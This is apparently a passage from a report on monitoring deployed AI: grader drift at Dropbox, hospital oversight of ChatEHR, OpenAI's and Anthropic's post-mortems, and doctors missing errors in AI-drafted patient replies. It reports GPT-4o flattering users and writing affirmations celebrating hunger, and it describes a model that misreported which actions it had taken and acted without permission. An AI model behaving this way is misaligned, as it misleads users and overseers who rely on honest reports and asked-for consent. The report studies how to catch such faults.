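Wang and Meyerzon give an example of grader drift. Dropbox's best relevance grader ran on OpenAI's o3, which was too expensive to use on everything, so Dropbox moved the same instructions to a cheaper model, gpt-oss-120b, whose ratings matched people's less well. Dropbox measures the mismatch by squaring the gap between the grader's rating and the person's, averaging the squares and putting the result on a scale from 0 to 100. After Dropbox used DSPy to rewrite the instructions, the cheaper model's mismatch fell from 8.83 to 4.86. If 100 stands for the largest possible gap of four points, the typical gap fell from about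 1.2 points to 0.9.

A still smaller model, gemma-3-12b, produced 358 unreadable responses out of 856. Dropbox counted these as completely wrong. A team that discarded them would have judged the grader only on the other 498 and lost two-fifths of the scores on its dashboard. New instructions cut the unreadable responses to nine, but Dropbox still found the model too weak for its most important grading.

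Some of the instructions DSPy proposed also changed the grading standard by replacing the scale of 1 to 5 with one of 1 to 3 or 1 to 4, until Dropbox forbade this. A change of scale is easier to spot than people gradually becoming stricter, as voters on Chatbot Arena apparently did.

### When a gold set goes stale

A gold set can detect a change in the model only while the gold answers are still right. If the Lisbon opening moves again, to 2 June, and the gold answer is still "17 May", the test will count Dash's correct answer as a failure. Storing the documents with the question avoids this, because Dash then always searches the same files, but the set gradually stops resembling what users ask about.

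A gold set also becomes less useful as engineers fix the failures in it. If Dash passes every test, the score can't improve and gives no information about new kinds of failure. Husain and Shankar suggest running such tests less often or retiring them, especially if they need an expensive grader. They would keep cheap tests and tests for failures that would do serious harm.

Dropbox refreshes its test set with low-scoring requests from live traffic. These have included requests involving rare file formats and long conversations that the system cut short. Adding only failures makes the set harder, so the score can fall even if Dash hasn't changed. To measure this, a team can run the same version of Dash on the old and new test sets. If it scores 92% on the old set and 85% on the new one, the seven-point drop comes from the change in the test set.

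Husain and Shankar accept that scores from different versions of a set may not be comparable, and suggest following progress over longer periods with measures such as the number of active users. These are easy to track, but people may keep using a product that gives them wrong answers. Meyerzon prefers a lasting set of human-reviewed examples that Dropbox can use to test each new model or grader. A team can have both by keeping part of the set fixed and regularly replacing the rest. Someone still has to recheck the fixed part, since even a carefully made gold answer can go out of date.

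### Monitoring by capability

A hospital may use one language model for dozens of tasks, few of which will produce 1,860 checked outputs a month. In November 2025, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues proposed in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that hospitals group tasks by shared capability, such as summarising or translating, and monitor each group as a whole.

Their case starts from older medical AI, which developers trained for one task, such as predicting sepsis, on data from particular patients. Hospitals could expect each program to get worse as their patients changed, so it made sense to monitor each one separately. A general language model was not trained for a particular hospital task or population. Its weaknesses are more likely to affect several tasks at once, and a hospital that checks each task separately may see only a few scattered errors in each.

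Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft consultation notes and write discharge instructions for patients. In each task, the model occasionally leaves out information, but too rarely to cause concern. When the hospital looks at the three tasks together, it sees that omissions occur mainly when the input is very long. It then shortens the inputs for all three.

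Combining the outputs makes a fault easier to detect when all the tasks share it. Suppose the hospital checks 620 outputs a month from each of three tasks, and the error rate rises from 4% to 6% in all of them. Each task alone has about a 37% chance of showing a significant rise, while the combined 1,860 outputs have an 80% chance. But if the rate rises only in the discharge instructions, the combined rate goes from 4% to just 4.7%. The chance of detecting that is about 17%, compared with 37% when the discharge instructions are checked alone. The hospital therefore needs to look at both the combined and separate rates.

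Combining tasks also requires a shared definition of an error. A summary for another doctor should probably include a slightly abnormal blood test, but instructions for the patient may reasonably leave it out. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of capabilities yet, that one repair may not suit every task, and that high-risk uses will still need their own monitoring. Their example is hypothetical, and they don't test the proposal in a hospital.

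They suggest that automatic graders screen outputs often and cheaply, and that people review the flagged cases. They also want people to check the graders periodically, which is essential because people who see only flagged cases never learn what the graders missed.

### What Stanford found when it monitored ChatEHR

In a review cited by Dolin and colleagues, only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. Stanford Medicine has published unusually detailed results for ChatEHR, a system that lets clinicians ask a language model about a patient's record. ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page.

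*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stanford monitors its two main uses of LLMs differently. Seven automations do fixed jobs, such as finding patients who might be suitable for hospice care. For each new automation, Stanford makes a gold set labelled by clinicians and reruns it whenever the underlying model changes. Staff also re-extract some of the patient records in the gold set to check whether the data reaching the model has changed. Clinicians add new judgements as they work, and 81% of their feedback on the hospice automation was positive, meaning they agreed the patient might be suitable. This figure resembles precision, so it doesn't show how many suitable patients the model missed.

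Clinicians can also ask ChatEHR anything, so no gold set can cover all their questions. Stanford checks the summaries in a 10% sample of these conversations. A program splits each summary into short passages and searches the patient's record for related text, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether that text supports the passage.

| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September to December 2025 |
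|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Of which contradicted by the record | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Of which absent from the record | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The fall from 2.49 to 2.33 is too small to show that ChatEHR improved. A difference this large could easily arise by chance even if unsupported claims were scattered randomly among the summaries, and they were actually concentrated in some summaries, which makes the averages less certain. The group of users had also grown from about 150 in the pilot to more than 1,000, and they may have asked for different things.

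The average of 2.33 is also uncertain, because Shah and colleagues don't report the grader's sensitivity or false-alarm rate. If the search missed the relevant part of a long record, the grader would count a true statement as unsupported. Manual review found the errors mostly involved the order of events, numbers, who had done something, and the overall plan of care. This suggests many flagged claims were real mistakes, but it doesn't give a rate Stanford could use to correct the average.

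Another language model decided which outputs counted as summaries. Clinicians checked how it had sorted 100 requests into types such as summarising and answering questions, and agreed with it 69.5% of the time on average. One of the examples in its instructions assigns a request for a discharge summary to "text classification" instead of "summarization", so the model may have left some summaries out. A hospital that monitored by capability would face the same problem, since it would have to sort every output before combining them.

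User ratings can't replace the grader, since people report only the errors they notice. About 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback, and two-thirds of it was positive.

The grader also checks only what a summary contains, so its figures don't count omissions, which may be common. Physicians who gave feedback on 100 discharge summaries from MedAgentBrief, another Stanford system, found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to Stanford (2026).

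## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025: failures that monitoring missed

In 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and faults at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse for about a month. Both companies ran extensive automatic tests and later published post-mortems explaining why the tests had not stopped the problem. Outsiders can't check most of the figures in these post-mortems.

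### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised them and also endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and ChatGPT wrote them.

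OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the timeline:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update. |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete. |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving. Late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that go with every conversation. |
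| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the old version back. Paying users are due to follow later that day, according to The Decoder (2025). |

### How separate improvements can add up to flattery

In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of users and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

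A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A user describes a risky business plan, and the model can either point out the flaw or praise the plan. The main signal gives the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If feedback has a quarter of the weight, the honest reply wins:

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725, against 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.65

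Suppose that two changes each move a quarter of the weight from the main signal to signals that favour praise. The honest reply still scores higher after either change alone, but with both it scores 0.65 and the flattering reply scores 0.70, so training starts to reward flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users rather than people who wanted encouragement for a bad idea.

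OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares them with everyone else. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training, so the trial partly measured how well the model had learned to please people. A bigger trial would not have fixed this, because it would only have measured the same preference more precisely. If 55% of 1,000 people prefer the flattering version, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 58%. With 100,000 people, it runs from about 54.7% to 55.3%.

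The clearest warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, experienced staff who spend time talking to each new model. Some said the updated model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, though the company had discussed the risk for some time. The offline tests and the user trial both looked good, so OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back the update. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

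The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how many testers were uneasy, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be harmless. Without those figures, we can't calculate the testers' catch rate or false override rate, and a group that dislikes every change in tone would give poor warnings. However, OpenAI could have delayed the release and tested the impression, for example by showing the model the same weak essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and comparing the verdicts.

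OpenAI therefore had no test for sycophancy, and its testers lacked the authority to stop or delay the release. I think the authority matters more in the long run. A sycophancy test would have caught this fault, but the next fault may be one that nobody has thought to measure.

Users approved of the update in the trial, but OpenAI's monitoring of users then exposed its flaw within days. A thumbs-up rates a single reply, and a compliment that pleases users at first can become less pleasant with repetition. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time.

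### Whether behaviour can now stop a release

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block releases over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the only evidence was human judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early.

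In May 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. Its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 gives some evidence that this changed. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that the company cancelled the model's planned October release partly because of deception. Astra wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

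So bad behaviour can now block a release at OpenAI, though the company's 2025 promises may not be the reason. A lot else had changed in 16 months, and an AI that acts without permission is more alarming than one that flatters. The Astra decision also doesn't show what OpenAI would do with another model that users like but a few testers distrust.

### Anthropic's three faults

Anthropic offers Claude directly and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs Claude on three families of chips and aims for the same quality on all of them. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

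The longest-lasting one was a routing fault. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for extremely long inputs, and the answers got worse. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, which unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and had installed the fix everywhere by 18 September.

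On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt text. Someone who asked a question in English might get Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The other fault changed how Claude chose words. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word and picks from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic's TPU servers found these words with an approximate method, which occasionally gave completely wrong results. If Claude was completing "The capital of France is", the method might discard "Paris" and leave only unlikely words. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this fault. Engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying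 problem. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It also did so for Opus 3, where users' reports matched the fault, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution.

Anthropic has published the share of requests affected only for the routing fault.

### How a 1% fault disappears in an average

Anthropic wrote on 9 September in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices to customers, that the routing fault had degraded "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Both can be true because an agent may send many requests to complete one task. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of producing a bad answer, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.992⁴⁵).

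Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, later messages in it tended to go there too. As a result, some people got a string of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

An average hides this kind of fault. Suppose that 4% of Claude's answers are normally wrong, that a fault sends 1% of requests to a bad server, and that 40% of the answers from that server are wrong. In a random sample of 2,000 answers, a team could expect these numbers of errors:

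| | Answers | Errors without the fault | Errors with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good servers | 1,980 | 79 | 79 |
| Bad server | 20 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 2,000 | 80 | 87 |

The overall error rate rises from 4% to about 4.4%. At the normal rate, a sample of 2,000 answers would often contain anywhere from 63 to 97 errors by chance, so 87 would not look unusual. The team would need about 48,000 answers in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, by the formula used earlier for Dropbox Dash. But if it sorts the same 2,000 answers by server, it finds eight errors among the 20 answers from one server, where it would expect about one. At the normal error rate, that would happen about once in two million samples.

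The team can sort the answers this way only if it records which server produced each one and suspects that the server matters. The more groups it compares, the more false alarms it has to allow for, as with hourly alerts.

To find the routing fault, engineers needed a breakdown by type of server, which they did not have. Even a breakdown by platform would have given them a strong clue. At its worst, the fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and fewer than one in 250,000 on Vertex AI, so engineers could have looked for a cause specific to Anthropic's own service.

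But averaging can't fully explain why monitoring missed the fault. With the error rates in the example, a fault that hit 16% of requests would raise the overall error rate from 4% to nearly 10%, which a dashboard of live answers would probably show. Anthropic ran regular quality tests, but not continuously on the systems that served customers. It also hasn't said how much worse the misrouted answers were. If 8% of them were wrong, rather than 40%, the overall error rate would have reached only 4.6% in the worst hour.

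### Benchmarks, complaints and privacy

Anthropic's benchmarks did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, it might write a line of code with a syntax error, run the program, get an error message and correct the line. A benchmark that checks only the finished program would count this as a success, even though the user waited longer and paid for the extra work. Someone reading the trace would have seen the mistake.

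Anthropic's checks were not sensitive enough to catch the word-selection fault. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought that Anthropic also needed a different kind of test. He noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of a program directly. Such a test could compare the approximate method's choice of words with an exact calculation and flag any mismatch, so the fault would not be hidden in an average. But this fault appeared only in certain configurations, and could come and go depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were switched on. A unit test would have caught it only by reproducing the right conditions. Anthropic eventually dropped the approximate method after finding that the exact one was no longer much slower.

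A simpler measure could detect the corrupted text, such as a program that counts Thai characters in answers to English questions. After the incident, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

Users' early complaints about the decline looked like the complaints any popular product gets, and Anthropic began to investigate only when they became more frequent and persistent in late August. Even then they were hard to interpret, because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day Anthropic changed how it distributed requests, but nobody connected the two at first because the change seemed routine and Anthropic had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes.

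Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. A complaint with a conversation attached was therefore useful both as a warning and as a record that engineers were allowed to read. Dropbox accepts a similar limit by keeping its labellers away from customers' data. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous quality tests on its live systems, and better tools for investigating the feedback that people choose to send, but it did not propose to relax its privacy rules.

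### The same trouble in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another post-mortem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April 2026, traces a new wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Faster answers, but users found Claude less intelligent |
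| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Claude forgot why it had done things and repeated itself |
| Limits on the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

The account closely resembles the one from 2025. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic again found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. It again credited users' reports with helping it find them.

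The new faults were in the software around the model, where a test that sends questions straight to the model would not find them. The checks promised in 2025 were for the servers that run the models, so these faults don't show that those checks failed. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the servers were not to blame. The continuous tests may have made that possible, though Anthropic doesn't make the connection.

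The idle-session fault was another concentrated failure. Anthropic meant Claude Code to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it delete reasoning again at every later turn. The bug got past human and automatic code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took over a week to find it. Anthropic described stale sessions as a corner case, but even if they are rare overall, they may be normal for some users. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, often leaves sessions for an hour or even days, and had 11 of them open when the post-mortem came out.

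InfoQ (2026) attributes the misses to differences between what Anthropic's staff and its customers were using. That fits the idle-session fault, which two unrelated experiments had helped to hide from staff. Anthropic has promised to have more employees use the public version. The explanation doesn't fit the reduced reasoning, because Anthropic's tests had found a slight loss of intelligence. The company accepted that loss because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic may have measured the loss correctly, but it misjudged how much its customers would mind.

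Anthropic's tests of the length limits were too narrow. It had told Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing found no harm. After the complaints, engineers ran broader tests, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. A drop this small is easy to miss. If a model's success rate falls from 70% to 67%, a team needs about 3,800 independent attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

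Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. During a gradual release, users who don't yet have the change serve as a comparison group. If complaints rise only among the 5% of users who have it, for example, engineers know to investigate that change, even if other changes are under way.

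Anthropic also later ran its automatic code reviewer on the code containing the idle-session mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 found the mistake when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The test resembles a check with a planted error, but one error isn't enough to establish a catch rate, and Anthropic doesn't report how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms.

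## Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

The catch rate of OpenAI's testers is unknown, but researchers can measure a catch rate if they choose the errors themselves. Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and colleagues did this with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington, in a study published in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025.

American patients often write to their doctors through a patient portal, a secure website linked to their medical records. Biro and Ratwani report in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that primary care doctors receive almost 50 electronic messages from patients a day. To save time, some hospitals have a language model draft each reply. A clinician can ignore the draft and write their own reply, or edit the draft and send it, which makes this an approval review.

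### Four wrong drafts

Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained a serious mistake:

| Mistake in the draft | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| A typing error in the name of a medication | The patient could confuse it with another drug |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | The patient could skip a dose or get one at the wrong time |
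| Too little urgency about a possible blood clot | A clot can travel to the lungs and kill |
| General advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis | Acid builds up in the blood for lack of insulin, and the child can die without urgent treatment |

According to epocrates' summary of the results, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors left each mistake uncorrected. Only five doctors noticed the diabetic emergency, and one doctor corrected all four drafts.

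Twenty doctors each had four wrong drafts to catch, and they caught about 30% of them overall. Between 13 and 15 doctors missed the mistake in each draft, so together they caught between 22 and 26 out of a possible 80. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed 66.6% on average, which would put the catch rate slightly higher, at 33%. Before review, 22% of the replies were wrong. With a catch rate of 30%, about 16% were still wrong when the doctors sent them.

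Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine) sent each wrong draft unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Since 13 to 15 doctors missed the mistake in each draft, four to eight of them edited the text but left the mistake in.

Catching the four mistakes required different kinds of checking. The typing error was visible on the page, but a doctor could catch the outdated vaccine advice only by knowing the current guidance. To catch the diabetic emergency, the doctor had to read the parent's message and think of a diagnosis that the draft didn't mention. Yet the number of doctors who missed each mistake differed by at most two, too small a difference to show that any kind of checking was harder than the others.

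In a survey afterwards, 18 of the 20 doctors said they trusted the drafts, 19 found them helpful and 15 thought they were safe to use. Only one doctor had caught every mistake, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had just sent a patient a reply with a mistake in it. They may have been judging the typical draft, which was fine. A hospital that relied on such a survey would wrongly conclude that its review was working.

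Biro and Ratwani suggest that software could highlight critical parts of a draft, such as medication names, for doctors to verify. Highlighting might have helped with the typing error, but it would not have helped the child with ketoacidosis, because the draft had no mention of diabetes to highlight.

### How far the result applies

The experiment included few doctors and few mistakes. If five of 20 doctors catch a mistake, the true catch rate for that mistake could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. More doctors would narrow this range, but the experiment would still include only four mistakes, all chosen by the researchers. If they had chosen more obvious mistakes, the catch rate could have been much higher.

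The simulation could have made the doctors look worse or better at catching mistakes than they are at work. They may have been less careful because the patients were fictitious and a mistake could harm nobody, and they could not draw on years of knowing a family. But 4 of the 18 drafts were wrong, and the researchers suspect that even the 14 good ones were enough to make the doctors complacent. A doctor who has seen hundreds of good drafts in a row may be even less careful.

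The experiment also had no group of doctors who answered the same messages without drafts, so it can't show how many of the doctors' mistakes the drafts caused. If 10 of 20 doctors writing their own replies would also have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach virus, the draft would account for only five of the 15 misses.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Shan Chen and colleagues (2024) in which six cancer doctors answered simulated patient messages with and without a model's drafts. With drafts, the doctors' replies became more like one another and more like the drafts. In a passage quoted in MHA Online's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors*, Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors may adopt the model's medical assessment and not just its phrasing. About 7% of the drafts could have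 led to severe harm or death if a doctor had sent them unedited.

### What clinicians do with drafts at work

Although doctors can miss two-thirds of the mistakes in AI drafts, hospital records show that they don't use most of the drafts they are shown. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed audit logs from 75 health professionals in New York over about ten months. These logs automatically record what each user opens and clicks in the medical records system. When the system showed a draft, the professionals chose "Start with Draft" only 19.4% of the time. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the model's instructions.

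Healthcare staff who used an AI draft took a median of 331 seconds to respond, compared with 355 for those who wrote from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But the system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, and anyone who read those drafts lost time.

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) compared AI drafts with the replies doctors sent at a Dutch university hospital. Doctors started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but in more than half of those replies, less than 10% of the wording matched. Some doctors may have clicked on the draft by accident and then deleted it. Only 227 of the 919 replies (25%) made real use of a draft, so the 58% figure is weak evidence that use was much heavier than in New York. Bootsma-Robroeks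 and colleagues take the results to imply safe use, but they measured time and wording and did not check whether the replies were correct.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) at Dartmouth estimated how much editing AI-drafted replies would need. They collected 146,000 real conversations between patients and clinicians, trained models on most of them, and tested the models' drafts on a few hundred messages. They compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently. No clinician at the hospital worked with these drafts, although the university's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes the portal as one that uses AI to draft replies.

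On the test set that Seegmiller and colleagues made public, the best model's drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of the drafts' content appeared in the clinicians' replies. Seegmiller and colleagues combine these figures into a single score and estimate that the drafts would reduce editing by about 26%. When they treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, the estimated reduction was 24%. So a draft can need heavy editing without being wrong, since by this estimate clinicians would edit a colleague's reply about as much.

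But some of the differences are medically important. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The model suggested a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The draft about the stomach virus in Biro's experiment also accepted a harmless explanation too soon.

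### Why low use doesn't mean few missed errors

Clinicians can reject a draft without checking its facts, simply because it is too long, too cheerful or unlike their own style. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but substantially edited the rest. In another, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. These findings show that clinicians are selective about wording, but they can still miss a factual error, such as a wrong dose, in a sentence they like.

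Low use reduces the number of patients who receive a wrong draft. If clinicians use a fraction *u* of drafts, the share that reach patients with an error falls from *e*(1 − *c*) to *ue*(1 − *c*), where *e* is again the error rate and *c* the catch rate. Suppose 7% of 1,000 drafts are dangerous, as in Shan Chen's experiment. If clinicians used 20% of the drafts and chose them only by style, they would use about 14 dangerous ones. At Biro's catch rate of 30%, about 10 of those would reach patients. If use rose to 60%, about 29 would. The three rates come from different studies, so these totals are illustrative. They would be lower if clinicians tended to discard dangerous drafts before using them, but the figures on use can't show whether they do.

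Doctors could use AI drafts more often without the drafts becoming much more accurate. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared drafts from Epic, a medical records software company, with drafts from two models run by a hospital. They preferred the hospital models' drafts and thought these would need less editing. The advantage was largest in completeness and empathy, and smaller in correctness.

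### What logs can reveal about rubber-stamping

A hospital can't run Biro's experiment every week, but its software already logs how clinicians handle each draft. Four measures might reveal rubber-stamping, and each has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

| What the log shows | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor approves 99% of drafts | Nearly all the drafts are right | The doctor approves whatever appears |
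| The doctor sends a reply after 15 seconds | It is a simple request from a patient the doctor knows well | The doctor skimmed the draft |
| The doctor changes no words | The draft needed no changes | The doctor didn't read it |
| The doctor never opens the patient's record | The doctor saw the patient an hour ago | The doctor didn't check the draft's facts |

Approval rates become less informative as drafts improve. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of all drafts and a rubber-stamper approves 100%. There is a 13% chance that 100 drafts in a row contain no errors, in which case the perfect reviewer would approve all of them too. The log also has to record whether anyone reviewed the draft. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that a measure can't distinguish justified trust from rubber-stamping if it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed a draft before approving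 it.

Review time is as ambiguous a measure here as it was for AI scribes. *Counting the Bandages* describes two hypothetical analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief. One compares it with the original company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the brief, likes it and finishes in six minutes. A manager who judged them only by time would prefer the second analyst.

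Trends in review time may be more useful than single times. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that don't rise when the work becomes more complex. The Dutch hospital's data contain a possible case. Among replies that made real use of a draft, the typical draft had 34 words in the shortest group and 100 in the longest. Doctors took about the same time to start replying after they last opened the message, 56 seconds for the short group and 55 for the long one. Reading another 66 words should take roughly 15 seconds, so the doctors may have skimmed the longer drafts. They may instead have read them while editing, since the time between starting and sending a reply rose from 43 seconds in the short group to 145 in the long one.

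Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the reply, and it treats every word as equally important. At the Dutch hospital, one draft told a patient who had had norovirus to wait three weeks before sending in a stool sample, and the doctor's reply said four. Changing only that number would have given an edit distance of one word, while rewriting only the greeting would have given a larger one without correcting the advice. Four to eight doctors edited each of Biro's wrong drafts without fixing the mistake, and a log of edit distances would have made them look diligent too.

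Whether the reviewer opened the source is a more direct measure of checking. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer checked drafts containing nine figures each. When the experimenter told it that the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Human reviewers may behave differently.

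Even this measure would miss much of what went wrong in Biro's experiment, because current vaccine guidance isn't in the patient's record and the signs of ketoacidosis were in the message itself. A doctor can also open a record and look at the wrong page. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the New York researchers could not tell for certain whether professionals had read the drafts they didn't use.

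To measure how often reviewers catch errors, a hospital has to plant errors, as Biro did, or recheck old drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had a physician review 100 real drafts from Stanford. The physician found errors in 57 of them, mostly in clinical reasoning. The sample included extra drafts that an automatic grader had flagged, so 57% is not the error rate for all drafts. Stanford's records contain both the draft and the reply the clinician sent, so a second doctor could check the replies that started from a wrong draft and count how many of the errors reached the patient. The hospital could then compare quick approvals with slow ones to find out whether its fastest reviewers miss more errors.

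## Doctors given wrong AI advice: randomized trials

All 20 doctors in Biro's experiment saw the same four wrong drafts, so the experiment can't show how they would have done with correct ones. A randomized trial can, because it assigns doctors to right or wrong advice by chance. Researchers have run such a trial on diagnosis. Others have tested ways to protect doctors from wrong advice, such as explanations, warning colours and having doctors answer before they see the machine's answer.

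### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran their first trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 physicians. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients) and could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o on each one.

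Half the physicians could see unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put a mistake into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, says they aimed for subtle but clinically significant mistakes that a trained doctor should be able to identify.

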